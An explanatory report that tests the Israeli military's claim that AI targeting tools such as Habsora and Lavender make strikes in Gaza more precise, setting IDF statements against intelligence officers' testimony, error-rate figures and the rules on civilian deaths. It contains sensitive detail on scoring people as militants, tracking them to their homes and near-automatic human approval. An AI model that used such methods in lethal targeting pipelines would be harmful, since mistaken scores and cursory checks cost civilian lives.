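# The Israeli military's claim that AI targeting makes strikes more precise

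## What has the Israeli military said about AI and precision?

The Israeli military, known as the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), uses software to help its intelligence staff find people and places to attack in the Gaza Strip. The IDF says this software makes their work more precise. Critics, including Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke anonymously to journalists, say it mainly served to produce more targets faster. The dispute grew out of the war that began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. The attackers killed more than 840 civilians and 350 soldiers and security personnel and took around 240 people captive, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Israel responded to the attack with a bombing campaign and, at the end of October,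 a ground invasion.

A target is a person or object that intelligence staff have identified as military and put forward for attack. A target bank is the stock of files on such targets that a military keeps ready. The Jerusalem Post (2023), which visited the IDF's bank, reported that in peacetime it usually contains command centres, lookout posts, and sites where Hamas or the Lebanese group Hezbollah make or store weapons. Shortly before a strike, staff check again that the object is still there and that no civilians have moved in. The IDF has the present system because it used to run out of targets. In earlier conflicts the air force had hit every target it knew of after a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, and in 2019 Israel set up a targeting directorate of several hundred people to fill the bank in advance.

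The argument centres on two decision-support systems, meaning software that gathers, ranks or suggests information for a person who makes the decision. Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel") deals with buildings and other physical objects. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes it as merging data from many separate collections and suggesting objects that may be linked to an armed group for an analyst to examine. Lavender deals with people, and holds cross-referenced information on suspected militants in Gaza. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean affairs, makes the same distinction between the two. Lavender came to public notice in April 2024, when +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that the IDF had used it to pick people to kill (summarised in Fortune, 2024). The IDF calls it a database.

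### Four meanings of "precise"

People on both sides use "precise" to mean at least four things. The first is identification accuracy, which is how often a person or object marked as a military target really is one. The second is weapon accuracy, which is how close a bomb lands to its aim point. The third is the accuracy of the collateral damage estimate, which is how close the forecast made before a strike comes to the actual harm to civilians and civilian property. Militaries have long used software to make these estimates. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes programs that simulate the spread of blast, heat and fragments, which planners can then lay over a map. The fourth is fewer civilian deaths across a whole campaign.

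A strike can be precise in one of these senses and not in another. A guided bomb can hit exactly the right room of a house whose occupant an analyst wrongly listed as a fighter. An officer can approve a strike that is forecast to kill five civilians, and the forecast can be exactly right. The error rate in identifying targets can also fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that analysts mark 1,000 targets and get one in ten wrong, which makes 100 errors. With a tool that halves the error rate but lets them mark 10,000 targets, they would make 500. A claim that AI makes targeting "more precise" therefore can't be tested until it is clear which sense is meant.

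### From the 2021 operation to the summer of 2023

The IDF began to talk publicly about AI in combat after Operation Guardian of the Walls, an eleven-day conflict with Hamas in May 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* took its headline from those statements. A senior intelligence officer, whose words The EurAsian Times reprinted, called AI "a key component and power multiplier in fighting the enemy". That remark is about force and fits none of the four meanings of precision. In Defense News' *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of ‘artificial intelligence war’*, Colonel Eli Birenbaum of the IDF's digital transformation division said that combining data could raise lethality by a factor of 10 to 100. In the same article, Nati Cohen, a former chief communications officer of the IDF who by then chaired a cybersecurity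 company, said the change made the military more effective, lethal and precise, and that finding targets now took hours instead of days. He probably meant precision in locating targets, which is closest to identification accuracy, but he did not say so.

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff until January 2023, made the best-known claims about volume. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* (2022) reported a speech in which he said the directorate now produced as many targets in a month or two as had previously been produced in a year. After he left the post, he said in an interview published as Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the IDF used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 operation, he said, the new "machine" produced 100 in one day, and the IDF attacked half of them.

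The two comparisons imply very different gains. Doing a year's work in a month or two is a six- to twelvefold gain. Going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a gain of about 730 times, but it compares an ordinary year with a few days of war, when fighters move about and reveal their positions by firing rockets. After visiting the target bank, The Jerusalem Post reported figures close to Kochavi's earlier claim: about 10 approved targets in ten days of work before 2019, and about 100 since. Tenfold is probably the better guide to what changed in routine work. Kochavi used "the machine" to mean the whole directorate, including its hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as its AI, so the 100 targets a day were the output of people and software together. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had still run out of targets of military value after ten days of the 2021 operation.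 If they are right, much of the extra volume was of doubtful use.

Kochavi also spoke of precision in a 2022 speech, using the example of a strike on a seven-storey building in a crowded city in the north, not in Gaza. He said the IDF knew which floor held the ammunition, destroyed much of it, left the building standing and hurt no noncombatants. That example combines two kinds of precision, identifying the right floor and having a weapon that can hit only that floor. He also claimed an overall result of one combatant killed for every two civilians in recent Gaza conflicts, compared with one for every seven in other wars fought by Western militaries. In JNS's report of the speech, he gives no method for either ratio. He credits precise intelligence and precise firepower jointly, so the ratios, even if accurate, don't show what the AI contributed.

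The Jerusalem Post reported a narrower claim after its visit. Staff could now "incriminate" a new target in three minutes instead of 24 hours, and had the resources to pursue low-ranking fighters whom they would once have ignored. The paper observed that this could lead to more errors or lower standards, but reported that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever. This claim about identification accuracy is important because low-ranking people are likely to leave less evidence than commanders do, but the paper gave no figure to support it.

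When officials described the system to Bloomberg in July 2023, they promised speed and human review in their reported remarks, but none of the four kinds of precision. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes an AI recommendation system that selects targets for air strikes and a second program, Fire Factory, that calculates munition loads, ranks approved targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An IDF official said that human operators vet and approve each target and each raid plan. The colonel in charge of digital transformation, whom the press named only as Uri, said "What used to take hours now takes minutes", with a few minutes more for human review (Inquirer Technology, *Israel uses AI to facilitate military operations*, 2023). The report also mentions the idea that such algorithms might reduce casualties,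 but the version in The Japan Times attributes it to unnamed "proponents", not to the IDF.

During this period, the military acknowledged a question of transparency about how its algorithms reach their conclusions, but stressed that soldiers scrutinise the systems closely and can review the process, according to Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*. Transparency matters for identification because analysts have less to check if they cannot see why a program flagged a building.

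### The statements of November 2023

On 2 November 2023, four weeks into the war, the IDF Spokesperson said in a statement about the targeting directorate, quoted by +972 Magazine, that Habsora "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" and improves accurate, high-quality intelligence material. A senior intelligence official added that with Habsora the IDF could prepare "precision strikes" that would hurt the enemy badly and do "minimal damage to non-combatants". The Times of Israel reported that the IDF also said AI helped to "produce reliable targets quickly and accurately".

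The statement uses three of the four meanings. "Reliable" and "accurately" refer to identification. "Precision strikes" refers to the weapon, although the statement doesn't explain how a tool that suggests buildings would make a bomb land closer to its target. RUSI's commentary treats munitions as a separate matter, and says that Israel has large stocks of precision weapons and can limit or widen the destruction as it chooses. "Minimal damage to non-combatants" is a promise about the result for civilians. The statement doesn't mention the collateral damage estimate, the step where software could most directly help a commander spare civilians.

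The statement also described a safeguard. The machine's recommendation had to match an identification made by a person, van der Hoeven reports from the IDF's website in *AI picks targets in Gaza war*. This check is weaker if the analyst sees the recommendation before making the identification. RUSI's commentary points out that the IDF did not describe how Habsora creates its recommendations or what happens when the person and the program disagree.

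That week's announcements emphasized volume at least as much as precision. According to van der Hoeven's summary of the IDF's page, the directorate's purpose was to produce targets on a large scale. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), a senior intelligence official said the IDF had struck more than 11,000 targets since 7 October and destroyed 150 tunnel targets on the first day of the invasion. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate produced about 150 targets a day and had tripled its list since the war began. The same article praised the directorate's precision, citing a Hamas anti-tank crew that a jet killed within six minutes of a sensor detecting it. But it also reported that the scale of the war had caught the directorate off guard, and that Military Intelligence had never rehearsed operations of that size on the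 Gaza front. Any accuracy the staff had achieved in peacetime was therefore untested under these conditions.

Other officers had described the bombing itself quite differently. On 9 October the IDF's spokesperson, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", in +972's rendering. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that every attack had a legitimate military target but that the air force had struck whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". Neither man was talking about Habsora, and a tool can identify a building correctly regardless of how the air force then bombs it. But their remarks are hard to reconcile with a general promise of minimal harm.

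### The explainer of June 2024

The IDF describes the tools most fully in its document on data technologies, published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. In this rebuttal, the IDF rejects as "completely false" the reports that Habsora and Lavender select targets autonomously and that it uses them for unlawful strikes.

Under the procedure it sets out, an analyst works from material that intelligence staff have already gathered, assessed and categorised, such as satellite images, intercepted communications, informants' reports and captured documents. If Habsora suggests an object, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, including its sources and any other relevant ones, and decide whether the object counts as a military one. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. Other professionals then add their assessments, and an operational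 commander, who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike. The IDF's procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each attack, and do not allow approval by category. Under the rule for Lavender, a person's presence in the database is not enough on its own to identify him as a target.

In its explainer, the IDF writes that the tools make intelligence analysis "more informed and precise, and less prone to errors" because they bring the analyst the most recent and relevant sources. This is a claim about identification accuracy. The tools produce no intelligence that an analyst could not have reached without them, so the benefit is that people overlook less. That is plausible, since someone searching dozens of collections by hand may well miss the one record showing that a workshop has become a shelter. The benefit also depends on the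 analyst having time to read what the tool finds, and on the records being correct, because merging files does not fix errors in them.

In the same document, the IDF says less about the other meanings of precision, and nothing about weapon accuracy. It says that staff base the collateral damage estimate on all reasonably available information, but it does not credit Habsora or Lavender with improving the estimate. It mentions fewer civilian deaths only in the conclusion, where it says that using modern technologies helps to reduce unintended harm to civilians.

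The military's emphasis had changed since 2021. Kochavi was proud of a machine that generated 100 targets a day, but the explainer says the tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both can be true if his machine was the directorate and its people. The explainer gives no daily totals, and on output it says only that the tools are more efficient than manual work. Later statements also emphasised human control. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post in December 2024 that the tools had minimised collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. This is a firmer claim about results than any in the explainer. In September 2026, responding to the film *NAZA*, the IDF repeated that trained people, not AI, make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

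Most of the explainer describes what the rules require analysts to do, which may differ from what they did in the busiest weeks of the war. It gives no numbers to support its claim about errors. Even after the October 2026 update, it contains no error rate for either tool, no test results, and no comparison between analysts who used the tools and those who did not.

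## Is Lavender only a database, and do people really check its output?

The IDF wrote its June 2024 explainer to answer press reports, the most detailed of which was +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published with Local Call on 3 April. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the investigation on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find people to kill during the war. He shared their accounts with the Guardian before publication, according to Ednews, a news site that reprinted part of the Guardian's article. The news agency UPI (2024) wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the investigation. But the Guardian and +972 relied on the same six officers, so the Guardian's article adds no new witnesses.

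### How the officers say it worked

Before the war, the officers said, the IDF reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even if civilians were present. To classify a man this way, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his rank, find his address and contact details, and learn when he was at home. Staff could manage this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the IDF extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so intelligence staff did not know who they were.

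Lavender filled that gap. The officers said that staff trained it on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, to identify characteristics ("features") that these men shared. The software then searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The clearest examples of features in +972 Magazine come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't name Lavender, so these may not be Lavender's inputs. In a war, many civilians also have features like these because they flee their homes and lose or swap their phones.

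The choice of training examples matters as much as the choice of features. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on these examples will tend to give high ratings to people who communicate like civil defence workers, and many of those people will be civilians.

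Lavender's ratings mark people only after someone sets a threshold. One of the six, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. He said officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. With a broader definition, the machine brought up police officers and civil defence staff. The 37,000 therefore counts people marked at one setting, not people killed or houses bombed. The total alone doesn't show that Lavender marked too many people, since the IDF puts Hamas's strength at tens of thousands of militants.

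The officers said the IDF at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged the results accurate enough. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had marked someone. For junior suspects, they only had to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day.

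Such a check catches only one kind of mistake. It misses cases where a militant has given his phone to his son or brother, because the voice is still male. B. said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's errors.

Officers might have wanted shorter checks because the list was so long. If each of 37,000 files took one hour, 100 analysts working twelve hours a day would need about a month to check them all, and finishing in a week would take about 440 analysts. But 100 analysts could still check about 8,400 people a week, so time pressure explains shortening the check better than it explains cutting it to 20 seconds. One source defended the shortcut, saying that war left no time to examine everyone and that only senior commanders were worth an officer's effort. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. These men partly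 approved of the practice they described, so their accounts are harder to dismiss as complaints from opponents of the war.

The next task was to find the marked men. Surveillance software linked people to their family homes, and tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked man entered his house, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian deaths. Staff could load names in bulk. One source said he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. The tracking did nothing to correct a mistaken identification, because a program that follows a phone follows whoever carries it. The sources said that on several occasions the target wasn't in the house when the bomb fell, because nobody had verified his presence in real time.

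The officers gave conflicting accounts of how long this lasted, and +972 Magazine's article doesn't resolve them. The article dates the blanket approval to about two weeks into the war, and one source said that everyone Lavender had marked ended up in the tracking programs some weeks later. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was nearly over by the time the IDF approved the automatic use of the lists.

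### The IDF's replies of April 2024

The IDF Spokesperson told +972 Magazine that the military did not use AI to incriminate targets, that its tools were "auxiliary", and that an analyst had to examine each target independently. The IDF gave the Guardian a longer statement, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The Guardian's version opens with a sentence missing from the copy on the IDF's website. In that sentence, the IDF called some of the newspaper's claims baseless and said that others reflected "a flawed understanding" of its directives and of international law. So even in its first reply, the IDF did not reject every claim as factually false.

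In the rest of the statement, the IDF said that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on the military operatives of terrorist organisations, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also denied having any AI that "identifies" militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. It also said that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. The policy could be unchanged even if the officers are right about the new treatment of junior men, since the IDF may have had a rule that allowed it to attack them but seldom used it before. The statement does not mention tracking software or how long analysts spent on each person.

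On 7 April Nadav Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, repeated the defence on social media. He called Lavender "a mere database that cross-checks existing information", similar to those of other militaries, and said that every target needed the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. UPI reasonably objected that, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, a database of supposed Hamas members is in effect a list of potential targets. Such a list still differs from a list of approved targets if people seriously check the names before approving them, but B. denied that they did.

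### Storing links and scoring people

A database stores records and returns them on request. An analyst who types in a phone number might get the owner's name, his address and three intelligence reports that mention him. Cross-referencing joins records about the same person from separate collections. Each fact the analyst sees comes from something a source reported.

A scoring model produces an estimate that no source reported. Engineers give an algorithm examples of known militants, the algorithm finds the features that distinguish them from other people, and the resulting model uses anyone's features to calculate a score. That score can be wrong even when all the records used to calculate it are accurate.

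Calling Lavender a "database" doesn't settle whether it rates people, because a database can contain ratings. A table might have a row for each person and columns for phone, address and contacts. If a model fills one more column with a rating, the table is still a database, and a user can sort it by that column and take every row above 80. A program could also produce a ranked list of suspects without any machine learning, by counting how many sources link each man to Hamas. The IDF could then truthfully deny that AI had made the list.

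The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist addresses the officers' claim, but it is hard to reconcile with a talk one of its own officers had given the year before. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre, named in the press only as Colonel Yoav, spoke at a conference at Tel Aviv University in 2023. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system then in use that "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said it did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. He also said that in the May 2021 operation the unit had used AI to identify commanders of Hamas missile units and to build a bank of 200 new targets.

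+972 Magazine obtained footage of the talk and its slides. The slides showed a machine that takes in data on known Hamas operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by how closely they match. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said. The Guardian reported on the talk on 11 April 2024, about a week after the IDF's denial.

The method he described resembles what machine-learning researchers call positive-unlabelled learning. The trainers have confirmed examples of militants but none of non-militants, because nobody has individually checked and cleared the rest of the population. A model can still rank other people by how much they resemble the known militants, but its makers can't tell how many of the high-ranking people are innocent unless they investigate a sample of them, as the six officers said the IDF did with Lavender.

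The colonel did not name the system, and it may not have been Lavender. But the IDF's denial covered any AI system it uses, so the colonel's account still conflicts with the denial. The IDF might have retired the system before April 2024, but it has not said so in its published replies. Most likely, the IDF uses "identifies" for the formal finding that someone is a lawful target, which under its rules only an analyst can make. The colonel likewise said that "people of flesh and blood" decide. But this reading does little to defend the words "tries to predict", because rating strangers by their likeness to known militants is prediction in the ordinary sense.

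The IDF's later explainer does not repeat the statement that the IDF uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist. It says instead that presence in Lavender is not enough on its own, a rule that still allows analysts to rely partly on the database. The IDF also writes that Lavender "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives" and for telling them apart from civilians, so it accepts that the database plays some part in identification. The IDF does not say how much more evidence an analyst needs.

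### The film *NAZA* and the seven stages

The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor showed their documentary *NAZA*, titled after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, at the Venice Film Festival. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors write that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation. They also say that they had already used some of this testimony in investigative reports for the magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. Some of the 24 may therefore be among the six officers of 2024, so the two groups can't be assumed to total 30 witnesses.

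The IDF replied on 11 September that nobody could verify who the interviewees were, or even whether they had served in the military. It added that only people select and approve strikes. Three days later, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a legal review and an inquiry into whether someone had leaked classified material to the filmmakers (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘Blood libel’*). The leak inquiry suggests that the IDF thought people with real access might have talked.

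On 24 September a military official set out the approval process for i24NEWS's *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). It has seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and cross-reference intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Planners outside intelligence choose the munition, the timing and the desired effect.
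4. Legal advisers approve the plan, attach conditions or send it back.
5. An operational commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage and decides.
6. Staff check fresh surveillance or intelligence before the strike, and may change or cancel it.
7. A separate unit assesses the result.

The official said that the interviewees had all worked in the first stage and could not see what happened later. An analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume that the strike went ahead on that basis, even though planners had later changed the weapon or narrowed the target. This could well explain some of the testimony about civilian harm. But the official had not seen the full film and relied on press coverage, the filmmakers' public statements and the accounts of people who had watched it. It is unclear how the IDF could know where all 24 people had worked if it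 could not establish who they were.

The same official said AI does not produce lists of targets. This goes further than the IDF's other denials. It also conflicts with the IDF's November 2023 description of Habsora as a way to produce targets quickly, unless the official meant only approved targets.

The IDF's formal rebuttal followed on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes its seven points, including that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that Lavender is "not a database of targets approved to strike". By then the IDF Spokesperson's Unit had softened its claim about the witnesses, saying that they "usually" referred to the initial intelligence stages.

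The Guardian, which co-produced the film and has a stake in its credibility, published it online on 7 December. It says some interviewees took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). The newspaper also says it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. On their website, Abraham and Szor likewise say the 24 interviewees came from both intelligence and strike operations. One officer told them that he listened to families going about their lives and then gave the clearance to bomb, which is not a job for a first-stage analyst. If the leaked documents show interviewees giving such clearances, they would refute the claim that every interviewee worked only in the first stage.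 In the response i24NEWS reports, the Guardian does not say whether any of the documents concern Lavender.

The film's critics have a good case that its directors should have sought the IDF's response. According to the official, the directors did not put their allegations to the IDF before the premiere, and afterwards refused to give it a copy of the film or details of the incidents. In 2024, by contrast, +972 sought the military's response and printed it. Fabian (2026), in a Hebrew commentary for the news site Zman Israel, calls the film's claims serious but faults it for doubtful sources, missing context and a lack of investigative rigour. Without the IDF's answers on particular strikes, viewers can't tell which of the analysts' assumptions about later stages were wrong.

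However, the argument about stages matters less for Lavender than for civilian deaths. Under the official's own scheme, intelligence staff decide in the first two stages whether a man is a militant. Planners, lawyers and commanders then consider how to attack him, whether they lawfully may, and what harm the attack would do to others. They could question the identification, but the scheme doesn't require them to redo it. If an analyst spent 20 seconds on a man and the verifying officer accepted the result, the later stages would probably not have exposed a mistake.

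### Written rules and wartime practice

Both sides agree that Lavender combines several intelligence sources, that intelligence staff use it in deciding who is a militant, and that a person approves each target. B. said that he approved Lavender's choices almost automatically, which is compatible with the statement that AI never "independently" selected targets.

The IDF and the officers contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people, whether officers bombed from its lists, and whether an analyst independently examined every target. The IDF mostly answers the last question by citing its rules. Its April 2024 statement said that analysts "must" conduct independent examinations, and three of the seven points of October 2026 concern the contents of "binding IDF directives". The rules are some evidence, because intelligence staff train on them and can face consequences for breaking them.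 But they can't refute officers who say that the army itself authorised a shortcut.

Some evidence about practice favors the IDF, but none of it concerns how carefully analysts checked people in Lavender. The Jerusalem Post reported in September 2026 that the air force had sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians appeared near the target. This shows care for bystanders, but the crew could do it without knowing whether the target was really a militant. A Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald describes analysts vetting Habsora's recommendations before a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. This implies that they rejected some, but Habsora deals with objects, not people. Less favorably, The Jerusalem Post has reported that the volume of intercepted messages sometimes overwhelmed Unit 8200's analysts, which would have left them less time for checking.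 As of 7 December 2026, the IDF had not said how often officers overrode its AI tools' recommendations, according to i24NEWS.

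## Did the tools make strikes more precise?

The IDF made its most direct claim about results in a statement to the Associated Press in February 2025. It said that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had helped to minimise civilian casualties many times (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, 2025).

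### The case for the tools

Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at RUSI and a critic of the IDF, accepts that merging records can help analysts overlook less. In the 2024 commentary *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia writes that software should reduce unintended casualties by sifting far more data than a person can, as long as it rarely raises false alarms or misses what matters.

The best example is a tool for finding objects rather than people. A former officer told The Washington Post that the IDF trained an algorithm to search thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. The algorithm did a week's work in 30 minutes. If the rockets are buried under farmland, few people may be close enough to be hurt by a strike.

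Software can also help after analysts have chosen the target. Matías Rott, a cyber-intelligence expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026), gave the example of a building with another structure on one side and open ground on the other. A model of the blast can show planners which direction of attack would spare the neighbouring structure. They can also change the weapon. These changes can save people next door by using a better prediction of the blast, without making the identification of the target more accurate. Rott described what such software can do but gave no figures for how often Israeli planners changed a strike because of it.

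During Operation Gideon's Chariots, an offensive that began in May 2025, defence sources told Ynetnews that reviewers had rejected hundreds of potential targets because the expected civilian harm was too great or hostages might be present. This suggests that the later stages of approval could stop a strike. The evidence would be stronger with the total number of proposed targets, which would show what share reviewers rejected. The sources were also speaking 19 months into the war, and they didn't say that software had prompted any of the rejections.

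Supporters outside the army go further. All Israel News' *Israel’s use of AI on the battlefield* quotes a comparison of fighting without AI to performing surgery with a hammer and chisel. Its main example is the killing of Ibrahim Bayari, a senior Hamas operative, in Jabaliya in late October 2023. Intelligence staff could not find him, so they ran his intercepted calls through a program that estimated his location from explosions in the background. The tool seems to have solved only the problem of locating him, and the article says the strike caused significant damage in the area. The article also says, without giving numbers, that civilians make up a notably smaller share of the dead in Gaza than in Ukraine or Afghanistan.

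Fourteen months into the war, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made a different argument to The Washington Post. He said that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties.

### Errors that the tools made or passed on

One intelligence officer described two near misses to the Associated Press. In the first, the system misidentified students on an exam list as potential militants. The list, a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic with at least 1,000 names, was attached to several people's profiles, and the officer said the files contained no other incriminating evidence. In the second, a machine translation confused two meanings of an Arabic word that can refer to a payment or to the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The error could have put people who were talking about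 payments on target lists. The person checking the translation missed it at first, and the officer caught it because he happened to be there.

In both cases a person found the mistake in time, which is the purpose of human review. The IDF told the agency that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. But the second mistake had already got past its checker, and the officer said he had seen other targeting errors that did result from bad translations. The exam list also shows that merging data can spread a mistake as easily as it can correct one. A single misread file could have incriminated a thousand people at once, which is unlikely when an analyst builds cases one by one.

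Two people told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found a language-processing program less accurate than a human officer would have been. This is the only reported comparison between one of these tools and a person. The audit covered one component, not Habsora or Lavender as a whole, and a less accurate program may still be useful if officers can't read everything.

### Where the 10 percent figure comes from

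Critics often cite a 10 percent error rate for Lavender. The figure comes from an early check of a sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff found that Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases.

If staff checked a random sample of 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate for that list was probably between about 7 and 13 percent. The bigger doubt is about what they counted as wrong. The magazine describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but the officer B. took the 10 percent to be people outside its military wing. A policeman employed by the Hamas government might count as an error only under B.'s definition. The checkers could also use only the intelligence the IDF had, so they may have missed errors that came from mistakes in its records.

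The figure also does not describe every later list, because by B.'s account officers sometimes lowered the threshold. A lower threshold brings in people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate would normally rise. The sources said that the men Lavender wrongly flagged included relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Proper checks by analysts would have removed some of the errors before a strike, but some of The Washington Post's sources said that the IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, cut this to one at the start of the war, and sometimes went without any.

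At its peak, the list had 37,000 people on it. A 10 percent error rate would mean that about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake, though the IDF did not bomb everyone on the list.

It is also unclear whether a 10 percent error rate is better or worse than what came before. Lavender was an improvement if analysts working by hand would have misidentified 15 percent of the same men, but it made five times as many errors if they would have misidentified only 2 percent. The IDF's earlier record with senior commanders can't serve as the baseline, because Israel had followed those men for years and knew little about the junior ones.

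### Bombs and permitted deaths

Three officers told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs, which are less precise than guided ones, to kill junior men marked by Lavender, because it wanted to save its expensive bombs. One said the air force therefore did not strike junior men who lived in high-rises, because it would have needed a costly bomb able to destroy a single floor. If the man lived in a low building, the air force brought down the whole house.

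Most of the munitions dropped on Gaza across the whole air campaign were guided, according to a US intelligence estimate from December 2023 that put the unguided share at about 45 percent. Steve Ganyard, a former Marine Corps fighter pilot, told ABC News that a guided share of 55 to 60 percent would be higher than any country had reached in urban warfare. Officials and experts also told ABC News that pilots can drop unguided bombs accurately by diving or flying low.

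But a bomb that hits a house accurately still destroys it. In the RUSI commentary, Sylvia distinguishes a precise weapon, which hits its aim point, from a discriminate strike, which harms only the target. A 2,000-pound bomb with a guidance kit is precise, but he says its lethal radius is hundreds of metres.

The number of bystanders killed also depended on how many the IDF was willing to kill. Two of the officers told +972 Magazine that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, though it had allowed none in the past. B. said the number was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, and then went up again. The army accepted more than 100 for some senior commanders. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, also gave a figure of about 15 for a low-level member, according to The Washington Post. The US general Peter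 Gersten said the allowance for a low-level commander was typically zero in the campaign against the Islamic State.

In October 2026, the IDF said in a statement quoted by Ben Kimon that its binding directives "have never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It also said it had never planned or approved a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians.

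The denial is compatible with a ceiling, meaning a number of expected civilian deaths up to which an officer may approve a strike without asking a superior, while still judging each case. The United States used such cut-offs in Iraq and Afghanistan, as Sylvia notes. The IDF told the New York Times in December 2024 that its directives "further restrict" what the law would permit, which would also be consistent with a ceiling. But the officers said the allowance applied to all suspected junior militants, with nobody weighing the individual case. So even if a written limit existed, the IDF and the officers disagree about whether anyone judged each case. On either account, people chose the limit, and more accurate software would not have lowered it.

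### Estimating who was at home

A limit on civilian deaths protects people only if the estimate of who is in the building is roughly right. The IDF divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks, and reportedly used a simple statistical model to estimate how many civilians were in a building, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

A soldier described to The Washington Post how his unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the program showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier was stunned by how crude this was. The count missed people whose phones were off or out of power, and children who had no phone.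 He said that calling residents would have been slower but more accurate.

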